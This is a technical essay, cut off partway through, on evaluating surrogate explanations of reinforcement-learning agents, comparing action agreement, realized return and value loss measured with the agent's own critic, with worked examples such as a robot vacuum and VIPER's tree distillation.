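# Judging explanations of AI agents by the agents' own value estimates

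## Agents, surrogates and three ways to score an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the agent receives a new situation and a numerical reward from its environment, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Such agents play Atari games and Go, and control robots. Most now use deep neural networks, and nobody can read a network's weights as reasons for what the agent does. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to provide those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field.

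A common way to explain an AI agent is to build a simpler program that imitates it, and to read that program instead. One way to judge whether the imitation is a good explanation is to use the agent's own estimates of how good its actions are. To describe the problem with this method, we first need to define some terms.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A robot vacuum cleaner has one room left to clean and 20 percent of its battery. This is the *state*, the information on which the agent bases its decision. The vacuum has two possible *actions*, cleaning the room now or going back to the dock to charge first. Cleaning the room earns a *reward* of 1, running out of battery in the hallway earns −5, and nothing else affects the reward. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which here ends when the vacuum is back on its dock with the room clean or has run out of battery in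 the hallway.

Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode never ends, and it favours quick results. At a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

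The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The *true action value* is the average return from taking a given action in a given state and following the agent's policy afterwards. Suppose a vacuum that cleans before charging runs out of battery on the way home three times in ten. Cleaning now earns a reward of 1 immediately and an average loss of 1.5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.35, so its true value is −0.35. The vacuum should charge first, because that earns nothing immediately but leads to a clean room one step later, for a true value of 0.9.

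The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, and the learned function that holds its estimates is called the *critic*. The word comes from actor-critic methods. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that in these methods the actor selects actions and the critic estimates their value. The word also fits the value function inside a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no separate actor. A DQN agent estimates the value of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate (Cheng, Yu and Xing, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Suppose the vacuum seldom ran low on charge during training and its critic has missed the risk. The critic estimates 1.0 for cleaning and 0.9 for charging, so the vacuum cleans.

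### Surrogates and distillation

A *surrogate* is a simpler policy that imitates the agent in order to explain it. The usual choice is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state ("is the battery below 25 percent?") that ends in an action. Saulières separates surrogates from policies that are understandable from the start, which the agent itself follows and which don't imitate an opaque original. The survey lists 34 works that build surrogates. Half use decision trees, and the others use graphs, programs, rules or equations.

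*Distillation* means training a surrogate on the agent's actions, its value estimates or both. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, closely follow its simplest form, which has three steps. They run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, record every state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a simple model that predicts the action from the state. They try decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression. In the Atari games the state is a stack of screen images, so a neural network first condenses each stack into 16 numerical features, and the tree splits on those. One split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, a rule that a person can follow without knowing what it means in the game.

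Size can also make a surrogate hard to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the same method to 100,000 state-action pairs, and at a depth of 15 questions each tree has about 1,800 branching points. Anyone can trace one path through such a tree, but hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind. Software can still check it for errors, which is the paper's purpose.

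The plain method also has a gap. Once the surrogate makes a mistake, it may reach states that the agent never visited and for which it has no training examples. An older algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by running the surrogate, collecting the states it reaches, and querying the agent for its action in each one. It then adds these answers to the training data and fits the surrogate again. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) add the agent's value estimates to this loop, so the estimates shape the surrogate before it is scored. Their algorithm, VIPER, samples each state in proportion to how much value the agent estimates it would lose by taking the worst available action there. The training data therefore consists mostly of states where a mistake would be serious. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's and played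 Pong perfectly, using a symbolic description of the game rather than pixels.

### The three scores

*Action agreement* is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent pick the same action. *Self-estimated value loss* is the critic's value for the agent's action minus its value for the surrogate's action, averaged over states. *Realized return* is the return measured by running the surrogate.

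Suppose a surrogate of the vacuum has learned to charge whenever the battery is below 25 percent. In the state with one room left, the three scores are as follows.

| Score | Information it uses | Result for the vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | The actions of agent and surrogate in a set of states | No match |
| Self-estimated value loss | The same actions, and the critic's estimates | A loss of 0.1 |
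| Realized return | The rewards that follow when the surrogate runs | 0.9 on average, against −0.35 for the agent |

Action agreement does not involve rewards. Similarly, outside reinforcement learning, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines the fidelity of a classifier's surrogate as closeness to the classifier's predictions, and notes that this does not measure accuracy against what really happened. Where actions are continuous, exact matches are too rare to count, so agreement has to be measured by distance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), whose agent balances a mechanism by applying torque, compares the torques of agent and tree by their squared difference and their correlation. It reports the tree's return over 50 episodes separately, as task performance.

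Researchers use "fidelity" to mean different things, though often they mean agreement. Cheng and colleagues use it for a test in which the experimenter removes the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and checks whether the agent's performance drops. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the term to both the share of matching actions and the difference between the agent's and the surrogate's value functions, but treats the surrogate's performance as a controller separately.

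Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish more cleanly between an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its outcomes (the return it goes on to get) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes by the agent itself or by an observer). They complain that earlier work often conflated the three. In their example, a self-driving car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although turning left would reach the destination over the same distance. The sign explains the behaviour but has no bearing on the outcome. A surrogate that turned left there would score lower on agreement but get the same return. Action agreement therefore scores behaviour, realized return scores outcomes, and self-estimated value loss relies on the agent's own predictions. Beechey and colleagues deliberately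 leave aside whether a prediction is accurate, since they want only to explain how it comes about. But accuracy matters if people are to read a score based on predictions as a measure of what the surrogate gets wrong.

### Replacing the agent or understanding it

Which score matters depends on what the surrogate is for. This debate predates deep learning and began with classifiers. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, examined research on turning trained neural networks into readable rules. The standard framework for judging such rules included both fidelity, the share of test cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy, the share in which they give the right answer.

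Zhou argues that the two demands conflict wherever the network is wrong. On a case that the network misclassifies, rules that reproduce its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the right answer lose fidelity. If a network is right in 90 cases out of 100, perfectly faithful rules are also right in exactly 90, and perfectly accurate rules match the network in exactly 90. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It arises only on the network's errors, so a poor set of rules can often improve in both fidelity and accuracy for a while. But several research groups had already found rules that generalized better than the networks they came from, and making those rules fully faithful would have lowered their accuracy to the network's.

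Zhou argued that researchers had mixed up two goals. Someone who wants an accurate system that people can read is doing rule extraction *using* neural networks. The network is a tool, so fidelity to it doesn't matter. Someone who wants to know how a trained network works is doing rule extraction *for* neural networks, and should ignore accuracy. Zhou considered it undesirable in this second case for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how the network works.

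*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) applies the dilemma to agents, where it gets worse. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but an agent's environment has no list of correct actions. The closest measure to accuracy is the surrogate's average return when it runs. That return depends on which states the surrogate reaches, and because each differing action can lead to a different next state, the surrogate and agent may end up in separate parts of the environment. Two policies can also earn the same return while behaving quite differently. Bewley cites an earlier study of decision trees that imitated car-driving policies. Medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest ones, although the largest predicted the driving policy's actions with over 99.9 percent accuracy on unseen data.

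Bewley is blunter than Zhou about surrogates that outperform the original agent, calling this "an actively bad result" when the aim is understanding, because the surrogate may hide the original's limitations. If the vacuum's surrogate returns to charge when the battery is low but the vacuum itself does not, an owner who reads the surrogate will think the vacuum does too, and will lose the best chance to discover the flaw before the battery runs out. If the owner plans to replace the agent with the surrogate, the same rule is an improvement.

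Some published work conflates the two aims. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, asked whether people could understand and trust a surrogate of an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. They chose a decision tree as the surrogate partly because it had outperformed the agent. Their 30 participants then worked out which action the tree would take, and were scored on whether their answers matched the tree's action. This tests whether people can read the tree, not how much they learned about the agent, and a tree that plays better than the agent is a doubtful guide to the agent's behavior.

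The later study by Qian and colleagues shows that a surrogate's agreement with the agent and its return can differ widely. They distilled a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft into simpler models. The decision tree picked the agent's action in 78.0 percent of states but earned only 45.6 percent of the agent's return. Logistic regression matched the agent in 73.0 percent of states and earned 198.4 percent of its return. The team concluded that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a replacement, but for understanding the agent it would favour a model that earns about twice the agent's return and so explains little about why the agent lands badly.

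Bewley would go further and not run an explanatory surrogate. That seems too strict. A perfect copy would earn the same return as the agent, so a large gap in either direction is evidence that the surrogate is not a faithful copy, and the tree's 45.6 percent is a useful warning that its mismatches occur where they reduce the return. An equal return, however, does not prove that the surrogate resembles the agent. Bewley also faults VIPER for analysing the tree in order to prove things about the original agent, but Bastani and colleagues claim their proofs for the tree, which they intend people to use in place of the agent.

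### What "circular" means

Self-estimated value loss is circular because people want an agent explained partly to find out whether its judgement is sound, and this score relies on that same judgement to evaluate the explanation. The vacuum's critic does not account for the risk of running out of battery. This error makes the vacuum clean when it should charge, and it also makes the surrogate's decision to charge look 0.1 worse than the agent's when it is really 1.25 better.

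The agent fails in this state, and the surrogate misreports what the agent does there. A reader who sees a loss of only 0.1 will wrongly conclude that the surrogate differs from the agent only in minor ways and describes it fairly.

The score is still good evidence of what the agent treats as important, because the agent acts on its critic's estimates. A loss of 0.1 correctly shows that the vacuum was close to indifferent between its two options, but it doesn't measure how much return was lost. That would require true action values, which are hard to obtain, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) acknowledges in a related setting where an expert policy teaches a learner. The paper lists several ways to approximate them closely, including learning from logged data and taking advice from people. Checking how close a given critic's estimates are requires evidence from outside the critic.

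## Action agreement

Written as a formula, action agreement over a list of states $D$ is:

$$F_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of states in the list, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is the surrogate. The term after the sum sign is 1 where the two actions match and 0 where they differ. The formula contains no rewards or value estimates, so an outsider who can only watch the agent can still compute it. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) observe the agent's states and actions from outside and need no model of the reward.

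### Which states count

The formula leaves $D$ open, and the score for the same two policies can change a great deal with the choice of $D$. Suppose the robot vacuum always cleans while a room is left, whatever its charge, and the surrogate differs only in that it goes to charge below 25 percent. In the vacuum's own logs, 3 states in 100 have a charge that low, so agreement is 97 percent. The surrogate spends less time in such states because it goes to the dock as soon as it reaches one. If they make up 1 in 100 states on its own runs, agreement there is 99 percent. A grid with one state for each charge level from 1 to 100 contains 24 low ones, so agreement is 76 percent. If $D$ contains only low-battery states, agreement is zero.

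Bewley recommends using the states that the agent itself reaches as the default when the aim is to understand the agent, and selected states when someone has a particular question about it. That is sensible, since people who use the surrogate to predict the agent will mostly do so in states that the agent reaches. But people often most want explanations of rare situations, and a surrogate can score 97 percent and still be wrong every time the battery is low. The states that the surrogate itself reaches matter more to someone who plans to run the surrogate.

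An even grid has the opposite problem: it can include many states that never occur. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid of 10,000 states, with ten steps in each of four dimensions, for cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Every episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart almost still, and a good controller never reaches a large part of the grid. Some of the surrogates were soft decision trees, which weigh all the inputs at each branching point and assign a probability to each branch. Their agreement showed no obvious relation to their return, and the team suggests that the unvisited states may explain this.

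Even when a test uses only the agent's own games, agreement depends on which of those games it includes. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) trained decision trees to predict agents' actions in 13 Atari games. They recorded 25 playthroughs of each game, varying the number of idle moves at the start. In Space Invaders, the trees matched the agent in 78.9 percent of states when trained on four fifths of this data and tested on the rest, but in 99.5 percent of states on five further playthroughs. They then repeated the experiment with the game set to replace the chosen action with the previous one a quarter of the time, which makes playthroughs more varied. Agreement on the further playthroughs fell to 65.3 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same change made almost no difference (97.4 against 98.5 percent), so a single agreement figure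 is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

Bewley also describes a measure that needs no list of states. It compares how often each policy, when run, reaches a given state and takes a given action there. Only identical policies match perfectly, and a small tree can rarely be identical to a neural network. When the match is imperfect, a tree can improve on this measure without improving its agreement or its return.

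### Drift into unfamiliar states

Plain distillation gives the surrogate no training examples for the states that its own mistakes lead to, a gap that DAgger addresses. The surrogate is more likely to choose wrongly again in such states, and each mistake can take it further from the states it was trained on. Researchers call this covariate shift or cascading errors. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) gives the example of a car on a highway that has been pushed towards the edge of its lane and should return to the centre. Drivers who keep to the middle leave few recordings of that correction, so a model trained on those recordings could match the drivers in nearly every recorded state and still leave the road.

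Small error rates add up even without drift. Suppose a surrogate picks the wrong action in 1 percent of states, independently at each step, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The chance of an episode without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent.

How much those mistakes reduce return depends on the task. A surrogate that errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states it visits makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average in an episode of $T$ steps. If no single mistake reduces return by more than $u$, the expected loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. Bastani and colleagues point out that $u$ can grow with $T$. In cart-pole, a wrong push at a critical moment drops the pole and forfeits all later reward, so the bound grows with the square of the episode's length. With 200 steps, a reward of 1 per step and 99 percent agreement, the bound permits a loss of 400, twice the reward available,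 so 99 percent agreement guarantees nothing about return.

This is a worst case. In practice, a policy can make some mistakes on cart-pole and still do well. Bastani and colleagues found that a decision tree with a single split was enough for a perfect score.

Drift also matters less when people use the surrogate only to explain the agent. The agent chooses every action, so the surrogate's mistakes do not build on one another. They can still mislead a reader if something unusual, such as a shove or a sensor fault, puts the agent in a state outside the training data.

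Agreement also has to be measured by comparing actions in the same state. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller that compared the actions of the controller and its surrogate at each moment while the two drove separately. Once they have drifted apart, they face different situations, so different actions at the same moment are not necessarily a disagreement.

### A chain where agreement and return come apart

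Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which the surrogate with the higher agreement has a much lower return. The states form a row with the start in the middle. The last state on the right, $k$ steps from the start, gives a reward of $T - \alpha$, where $T = 3(k+1)$ is the time limit and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. On the left, $k-1$ steps from the start, the action "down" leads to a state that gives a reward of $T$. Going one step further left leads to a dead end with no reward.

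Take $k = 9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that $T = 30$. The best policy goes left eight times and then down. Of the two surrogates, one always goes left and the other always goes right.

| Policy | Path | Return | Agreement with the best policy, in the states it visits itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Eight steps left, then down | 30 | |
| Always left | Nine steps left, past the turning | 0 | 9 of 10 |
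| Always right | Nine steps right | 29.5 | 1 of 10 |

The left-going surrogate makes one mistake, at the turning, and loses the whole return. The right-going surrogate disagrees at every step until the last state, where right is the only action available, but loses only half a point. Measuring agreement over the row states that the best policy visits doesn't help, because the left-going surrogate then agrees in 8 of 9 and the right-going one in none. The contrast is sharper in a longer row: with $k = 99$, the left-going surrogate agrees in 99 percent of the states it visits and earns nothing, while the right-going one agrees in 1 percent and earns 299.5 out of 300. In general, the left-going surrogate's rate of disagreement shrinks towards zero as the row grows, although it still loses the whole return (Theorem 2.3 in the paper).

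The theorem proves that agreement can be a terrible guide to return. The right-going surrogate is plainly better for someone who wants to run it in place of the agent, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is the better explanation. Someone who reads "always right" and then watches the best policy will mispredict from the first step, while someone who reads "always left" will predict eight moves in a row correctly. But the left-going surrogate leaves out the turning, which is the only reason to go left, so its reader could predict most of the moves without knowing their purpose.

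### Driving and Mario

The experimental evidence is weaker than Bewley's summary suggests. The driving result, in which medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest ones, comes from a study by Bewley and colleagues. They simulated 11 vehicles that shared one policy and chose between five levels of acceleration on tracks with junctions. The trees imitated two hand-written controllers, not trained agents. One controller was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree can in principle copy it exactly. The other included a feedback rule that no finite tree can reproduce, and accuracy on it levelled off at about 97.5 percent. The accuracy of over 99.9 percent that Bewley quotes for the largest trees can therefore apply only to the first controller.

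The team ran each tree for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and counted a failure whenever vehicles collided or traffic stopped. Except after heavy pruning, trees that copied the first controller failed only once or twice on average. With so few failures, a twofold difference may reflect a single extra failure. The original paper is more cautious than Bewley's later summary. It reports that intermediate trees appear to fail less often than the largest, perhaps because fewer leaves mean fewer changes of acceleration and smoother driving. It also reports that less accurate trees generally failed more often. The study is decent evidence that the last fraction of a percent of agreement didn't make driving safer, but not that agreement and safety are unrelated.

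In the same experiment, trees trained only on states from the smallest of the five tracks did badly on the others, apparently because the arrangement of vehicles varied too little in those states.

The Mario case comes from Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), who distilled a neural-network agent for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft decision trees. Bewley reports that the trees learned to match the agent's actions in the states the agent visits, and that their average reward levelled off about 30 percent below the agent's as they grew. Going from six levels of questions to seven doubled the size of the tree and brought no improvement. Bewley takes this as a clear illustration that fidelity and return are different targets. Agreement scores for the two sizes would make it clearer. If agreement also stopped rising at six levels, the plateau shows only that bigger soft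 trees were no better by either measure. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations*, for example, the agreement of soft trees peaked at five levels on one task and then fell.

That paper also contains evidence for agreement as a measure. Its team distilled agents that drive a simulated racing car into kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Machines with up to about 60 percent agreement were useless as drivers, while those with perfect agreement on the test images matched the agent's score. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agreement predicted return better than the team's own alternative, which compared the agent's and surrogate's returns from the same starting points.

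### Agreement and return in recent work

Recent papers report both scores. Qian and Zhao, who introduced SILVER with RL-guided labeling, and Qian and colleagues, who followed it with ReShap, use the same formula for agreement, which sums over all states. Atari games have too many possible stacks of screen images to go through, so the percentages must come from a sample of states. The formula does not show whether the agent or the surrogate produced that sample.

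The two methods train their surrogates on very different amounts of data. SILVER with RL-guided labeling first calculates how much each feature of a state contributed to the agent's choice. It then sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions and, for each pair of clusters, keeps the one state that lies most evenly between them. The agent supplies the correct action for each state kept. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, so the surrogate learns from 36 examples, one for each pair of clusters. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which gives 153 examples. ReShap uses every state from its 1,000 episodes.

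Both papers highlight cases where agreement and return diverge. The agents in the table learned with two common methods, DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

| Method | Agent | Surrogate | Agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVER with RL-guided labeling | PPO, Ms. Pac-Man | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably below the agent's |
| SILVER with RL-guided labeling | DQN, RoadRunner | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly above the agent's |
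| ReShap | DQN, LunarLander | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's |
| ReShap | DQN, LunarLander | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's |

In RoadRunner, the tree chose a different action from the agent almost half the time and still did slightly better. Some of the game's 18 actions may be near-duplicates in most situations, since they combine movement, jumping, ducking and firing. These four cases are exceptions picked out for discussion in the papers, so they show that the two scores can diverge widely in either direction, but not how often they diverge.

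ReShap also produced some perfect but meaningless matches, because two of its agents, trained with a method called advantage actor-critic (A2C), had learned to always take the same action. The Ms. Pac-Man agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so the tree that imitates it has no branches and always outputs 8. Qian and colleagues rightly set these results aside, but the problem is more general. If an agent takes one action in 90 percent of states, a surrogate that always takes that action scores 90 percent and explains nothing about the other states. An agreement score should come with the score of this trivial surrogate.

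Linear regression shows that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. ReShap's version predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so the surrogate can average left and right and fire the main engine instead. When it imitated the PPO agent, its errors accumulated until the lander crashed, and its return was −258.1 percent of the agent's.

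### What agreement measures well

Agreement is how often a reader who uses the surrogate to predict the agent's next action would be right. Neither of the other scores measures this. Agreement also avoids circularity because it doesn't depend on the critic's estimates. If the vacuum cleans on a low battery and its surrogate charges, that counts as a mismatch, however small a loss the critic estimates.

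A surrogate can still predict the right action for the wrong reason. To test for this, Sieusahai and Guzdial identified the on-screen objects that mattered most to their surrogate and replaced those objects' features with values from other states to change the surrogate's prediction. They then checked whether the agent's action changed too. It did 72 percent of the time on average, ranging from 41 percent in Asterix to 95 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the agent and surrogate often rely on the same objects, but it is hard to know how high 72 percent is without a comparison against random changes of the same size.

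The main weakness of agreement is that it counts every mismatch equally. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a 20 by 20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner. The reward is -1 for each step and -10 for stepping into mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. If the agent goes up in these cells and the surrogate goes right, they disagree almost everywhere but can earn the same return. A surrogate that copies the agent in every cell but one, where it walks into the mud, gets a much higher agreement score.

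If an agent chooses at random between equally good actions, even a perfect copy of it scores badly on action agreement. For example, if the agent chooses each of two actions with probability one half, it and an independent copy pick the same action only half the time.

To fix this, the team gives the surrogate a set of acceptable actions in each state and counts any of them as a match. This also shortens the explanation, because the rules no longer have to reproduce arbitrary choices, but a reader no longer learns that the agent always goes up. More importantly, the team takes the acceptable actions from the agent itself, treating actions as equally good when the agent gives them nearly the same probability or value. The vacuum's critic gives charging a value only 0.1 below cleaning. If the tester accepts any action within 0.1 of the best, the surrogate's decision to charge counts as a match,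 and the score omits the one disagreement that would have exposed the vacuum's flaw.

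## Value loss measured with the agent's own estimates

Action agreement counts every mismatch equally. Self-estimated value loss weighs each one by its cost according to the agent's critic. In a state $s$, where the agent picks $\pi(s)$, the surrogate picks $\hat{\pi}(s)$ and $\hat{Q}$ is the critic, the loss is:

$$\hat{\ell}(s) = \hat{Q}(s, \pi(s)) - \hat{Q}(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$$

The loss is zero when the surrogate and the agent choose the same action, or when they choose different actions to which the critic assigns the same value. Unlike agreement, the loss is measured in units of reward, so readers can compare it with the return.

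A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the loss can never be negative and no surrogate can score better than the agent. In actor-critic methods, the actor sometimes picks an action that the critic does not rate highest, so small negative losses can occur.

### Why the losses add up to the gap in return

The case for this measure rests on the performance difference lemma. Bastani and colleagues prove a form of it as Lemma 2.1 of the VIPER paper. The lemma applies when the losses are computed with true action values $Q$ instead of the critic's estimates, and $V(s)$ is the true value of the agent's own action in $s$. If the surrogate runs for a whole episode, the losses in the states it reaches add up, on average, to exactly the agent's return minus the surrogate's.

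The proof takes a few lines. Let the surrogate pass through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and collect a reward $r_t$ at each step, and leave out discounting. The true value of an action is the average of its immediate reward plus whatever the agent would go on to earn from the next state:

$$Q(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t)) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Substituting this into the sum of the losses gives:

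$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right] = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V(s_t) - r_t - V(s_{t+1})\right] = V(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Each $V(s_{t+1})$ subtracted at one step comes back with a plus sign at the next. Only the first and last values survive, and the last is zero because the episode is over. What remains is the agent's average return from the start, $V(s_0)$, minus the surrogate's. With discounting, the loss at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. (The proof in the VIPER paper's appendix has $T^{-1}$ where the lemma has $T$, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

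The row of states from Bastani and colleagues illustrates the identity. The surrogate that always goes left loses nothing for eight steps. At the turning it enters a dead end and gives up 30 points, so its losses total 30, which is exactly its shortfall in return. The surrogate that always goes right loses nothing on its early steps, because the best policy could still turn round and collect 30 points in time. It loses only half a point, on its last move.

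The proof doesn't require the agent to perform well. With true values, the vacuum's surrogate has a loss of −0.35 − 0.9 = −1.25 when it goes to charge and zero loss afterwards, because it then cleans the room as the vacuum would. The total of −1.25 is correct, since the surrogate earns 1.25 more than the agent.

The strongest argument for value loss is that true value losses give the exact difference in return between the two policies, however much the policies differ. Even 99 percent agreement doesn't guarantee anything about return.

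The identity holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to break even with true values. One is that the states must come from the surrogate's own runs. In the row of states, the right-going surrogate has a real shortfall of half a point, but its loss measured on the best policy's path is zero, because the best policy could recover from a step to the right in every state on that path.

The episode also has to finish. Suppose a surrogate moves back and forth at the start of the row until time runs out. If the values leave out the time limit, as VIPER assumes they can, every step has a loss of zero because the best policy could still earn 30 from either state, yet the surrogate earns nothing. The missing 30 points are in the last term of the sum, $V(s_T)$, which is now 30 instead of zero.

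The identity applies to the total loss, so an average loss per step has to be multiplied by the number of steps in the episode. Even a small average loss of 0.1 per step adds up to 20 points over 200 steps.

The first condition also weakens the practical case for the measure. Anyone who runs the surrogate to find out which states it reaches can get its return without a critic by adding up the rewards along the way. The value losses then add a breakdown of the shortfall by state, which shows that all 30 points were lost at the turning.

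### How VIPER uses the agent's values

VIPER applies these losses in training. Each round begins as in DAgger, by collecting states and the agent's actions in them. The agent itself runs in the first round, and the latest tree in every later one. VIPER then draws a new training set from all the data so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, and fits a decision tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm. At the end, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds. A state's weight is the largest loss possible there:

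$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

The values in this formula are the agent's own estimates. VIPER uses the worst action because it has to set the weights before the new tree exists, when nobody knows which mistakes the tree will make. A tree-building algorithm can then count mismatches, weighted by state. The weighted count is never lower than the actual loss, but it can be much higher. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state has a weight of 10, even if the tree picks the action worth 9.9 and loses only 0.1.

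Bastani and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but for a related algorithm, Q-DAgger. Its surrogate's return falls short of the agent's by at most the episode length times the weighted training loss, plus a small term. If the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, this bound grows in proportion to the episode length, whereas DAgger's can grow with the square of that length. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck. Decision trees do not have such a loss, so VIPER is a heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

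The main experiment used Atari Pong. The agent was a DQN that played from screen images and won every game 21–0. The trees received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed, and chose between up, down and stay. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games. Bastani and colleagues compared it with DAgger, which doesn't weight its training examples, and found the smallest tree that reached each score. For a perfect score, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967. For a score of 20, the relative gap was wider, at 127 nodes against 3,459.

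The Pong result is not circular, because the agent's estimates shaped the trees but the trees were evaluated by their game scores. If the estimates had emphasised the wrong states, the small trees would have lost points. However, an agent that already wins every game 21–0 is a favourable case for relying on a critic. The comparison also doesn't include the trees' agreement with the agent, so it shows that the weights produced smaller trees that play well, but not that those trees resemble the agent more closely.

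Much of VIPER's strength comes from the loop it shares with DAgger, which trains the surrogate on states the surrogate itself visits. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) distilled agents into about 40,000 simpler policies and found that this worked better than training on states the agent visits. On simple control tasks, the surrogates almost always matched the agent's return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distilled a LunarLander agent into surrogates in one pass, without the loop. These surrogates crashed, with returns between −467 and −240, even as their agreement with the agent on the states the agent visits rose.

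VIPER's weights are not the best possible use of an agent's values. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) uses a value-based criterion to help choose each split. On three control tasks with six tree sizes each, this approach gave the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons with other methods, including a version of VIPER that trains on fixed data. But one of its settings was tuned by return, so the trees did not depend on the critic alone.

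### Agents without action values

Some agents have no action values to use. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the agents that Bastani and colleagues trained this way, for cart-pole and a toy version of Pong, had only those probabilities. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the action's value. The loss becomes:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(\hat{a} \mid s)$$

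Here $a$ is the agent's preferred action, $\hat{a}$ is the surrogate's, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes $a$ in state $s$.

The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. For the best policy under that objective, the difference between two actions' log probabilities is proportional to the difference in their values. An agent that was trained another way, or isn't fully trained, may not have this property.

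Without it, the loss measures how strongly the agent prefers one action. Suppose a policy-gradient vacuum cleans with probability 0.9 and charges with probability 0.1. The loss for charging is log 9, or about 2.2. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6, even though the battery, the room and the rewards haven't changed. If the vacuum is equally likely to clean or charge, the loss is zero, even if one action strands it in the hallway.

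The identity no longer applies either. Its proof requires an action's value to equal its reward plus the value of the next state, and a log probability contains no reward. The substitute can still be useful in training, because a confident agent has often learned that the choice matters. The trees' returns are still a fair test of whether it worked. The substitute would be hard to defend as a final score, since a loss of 2.2 doesn't correspond to any number of points.

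### Later methods that the critic steers

Three recent methods rely more on the critic to build the readable policy. The final results reported for all three are realized returns, but the methods use the critic differently during training.

*Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) uses a short, readable program in place of the actor in TD3, an actor-critic method with two critics. At regular intervals, the method takes the current program's actions in a batch of states and shifts them, in up to 50 small steps, toward higher average estimates from the critics. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines a population of 50 programs, favouring those whose actions are closest to the shifted ones and that use more of the state's variables.

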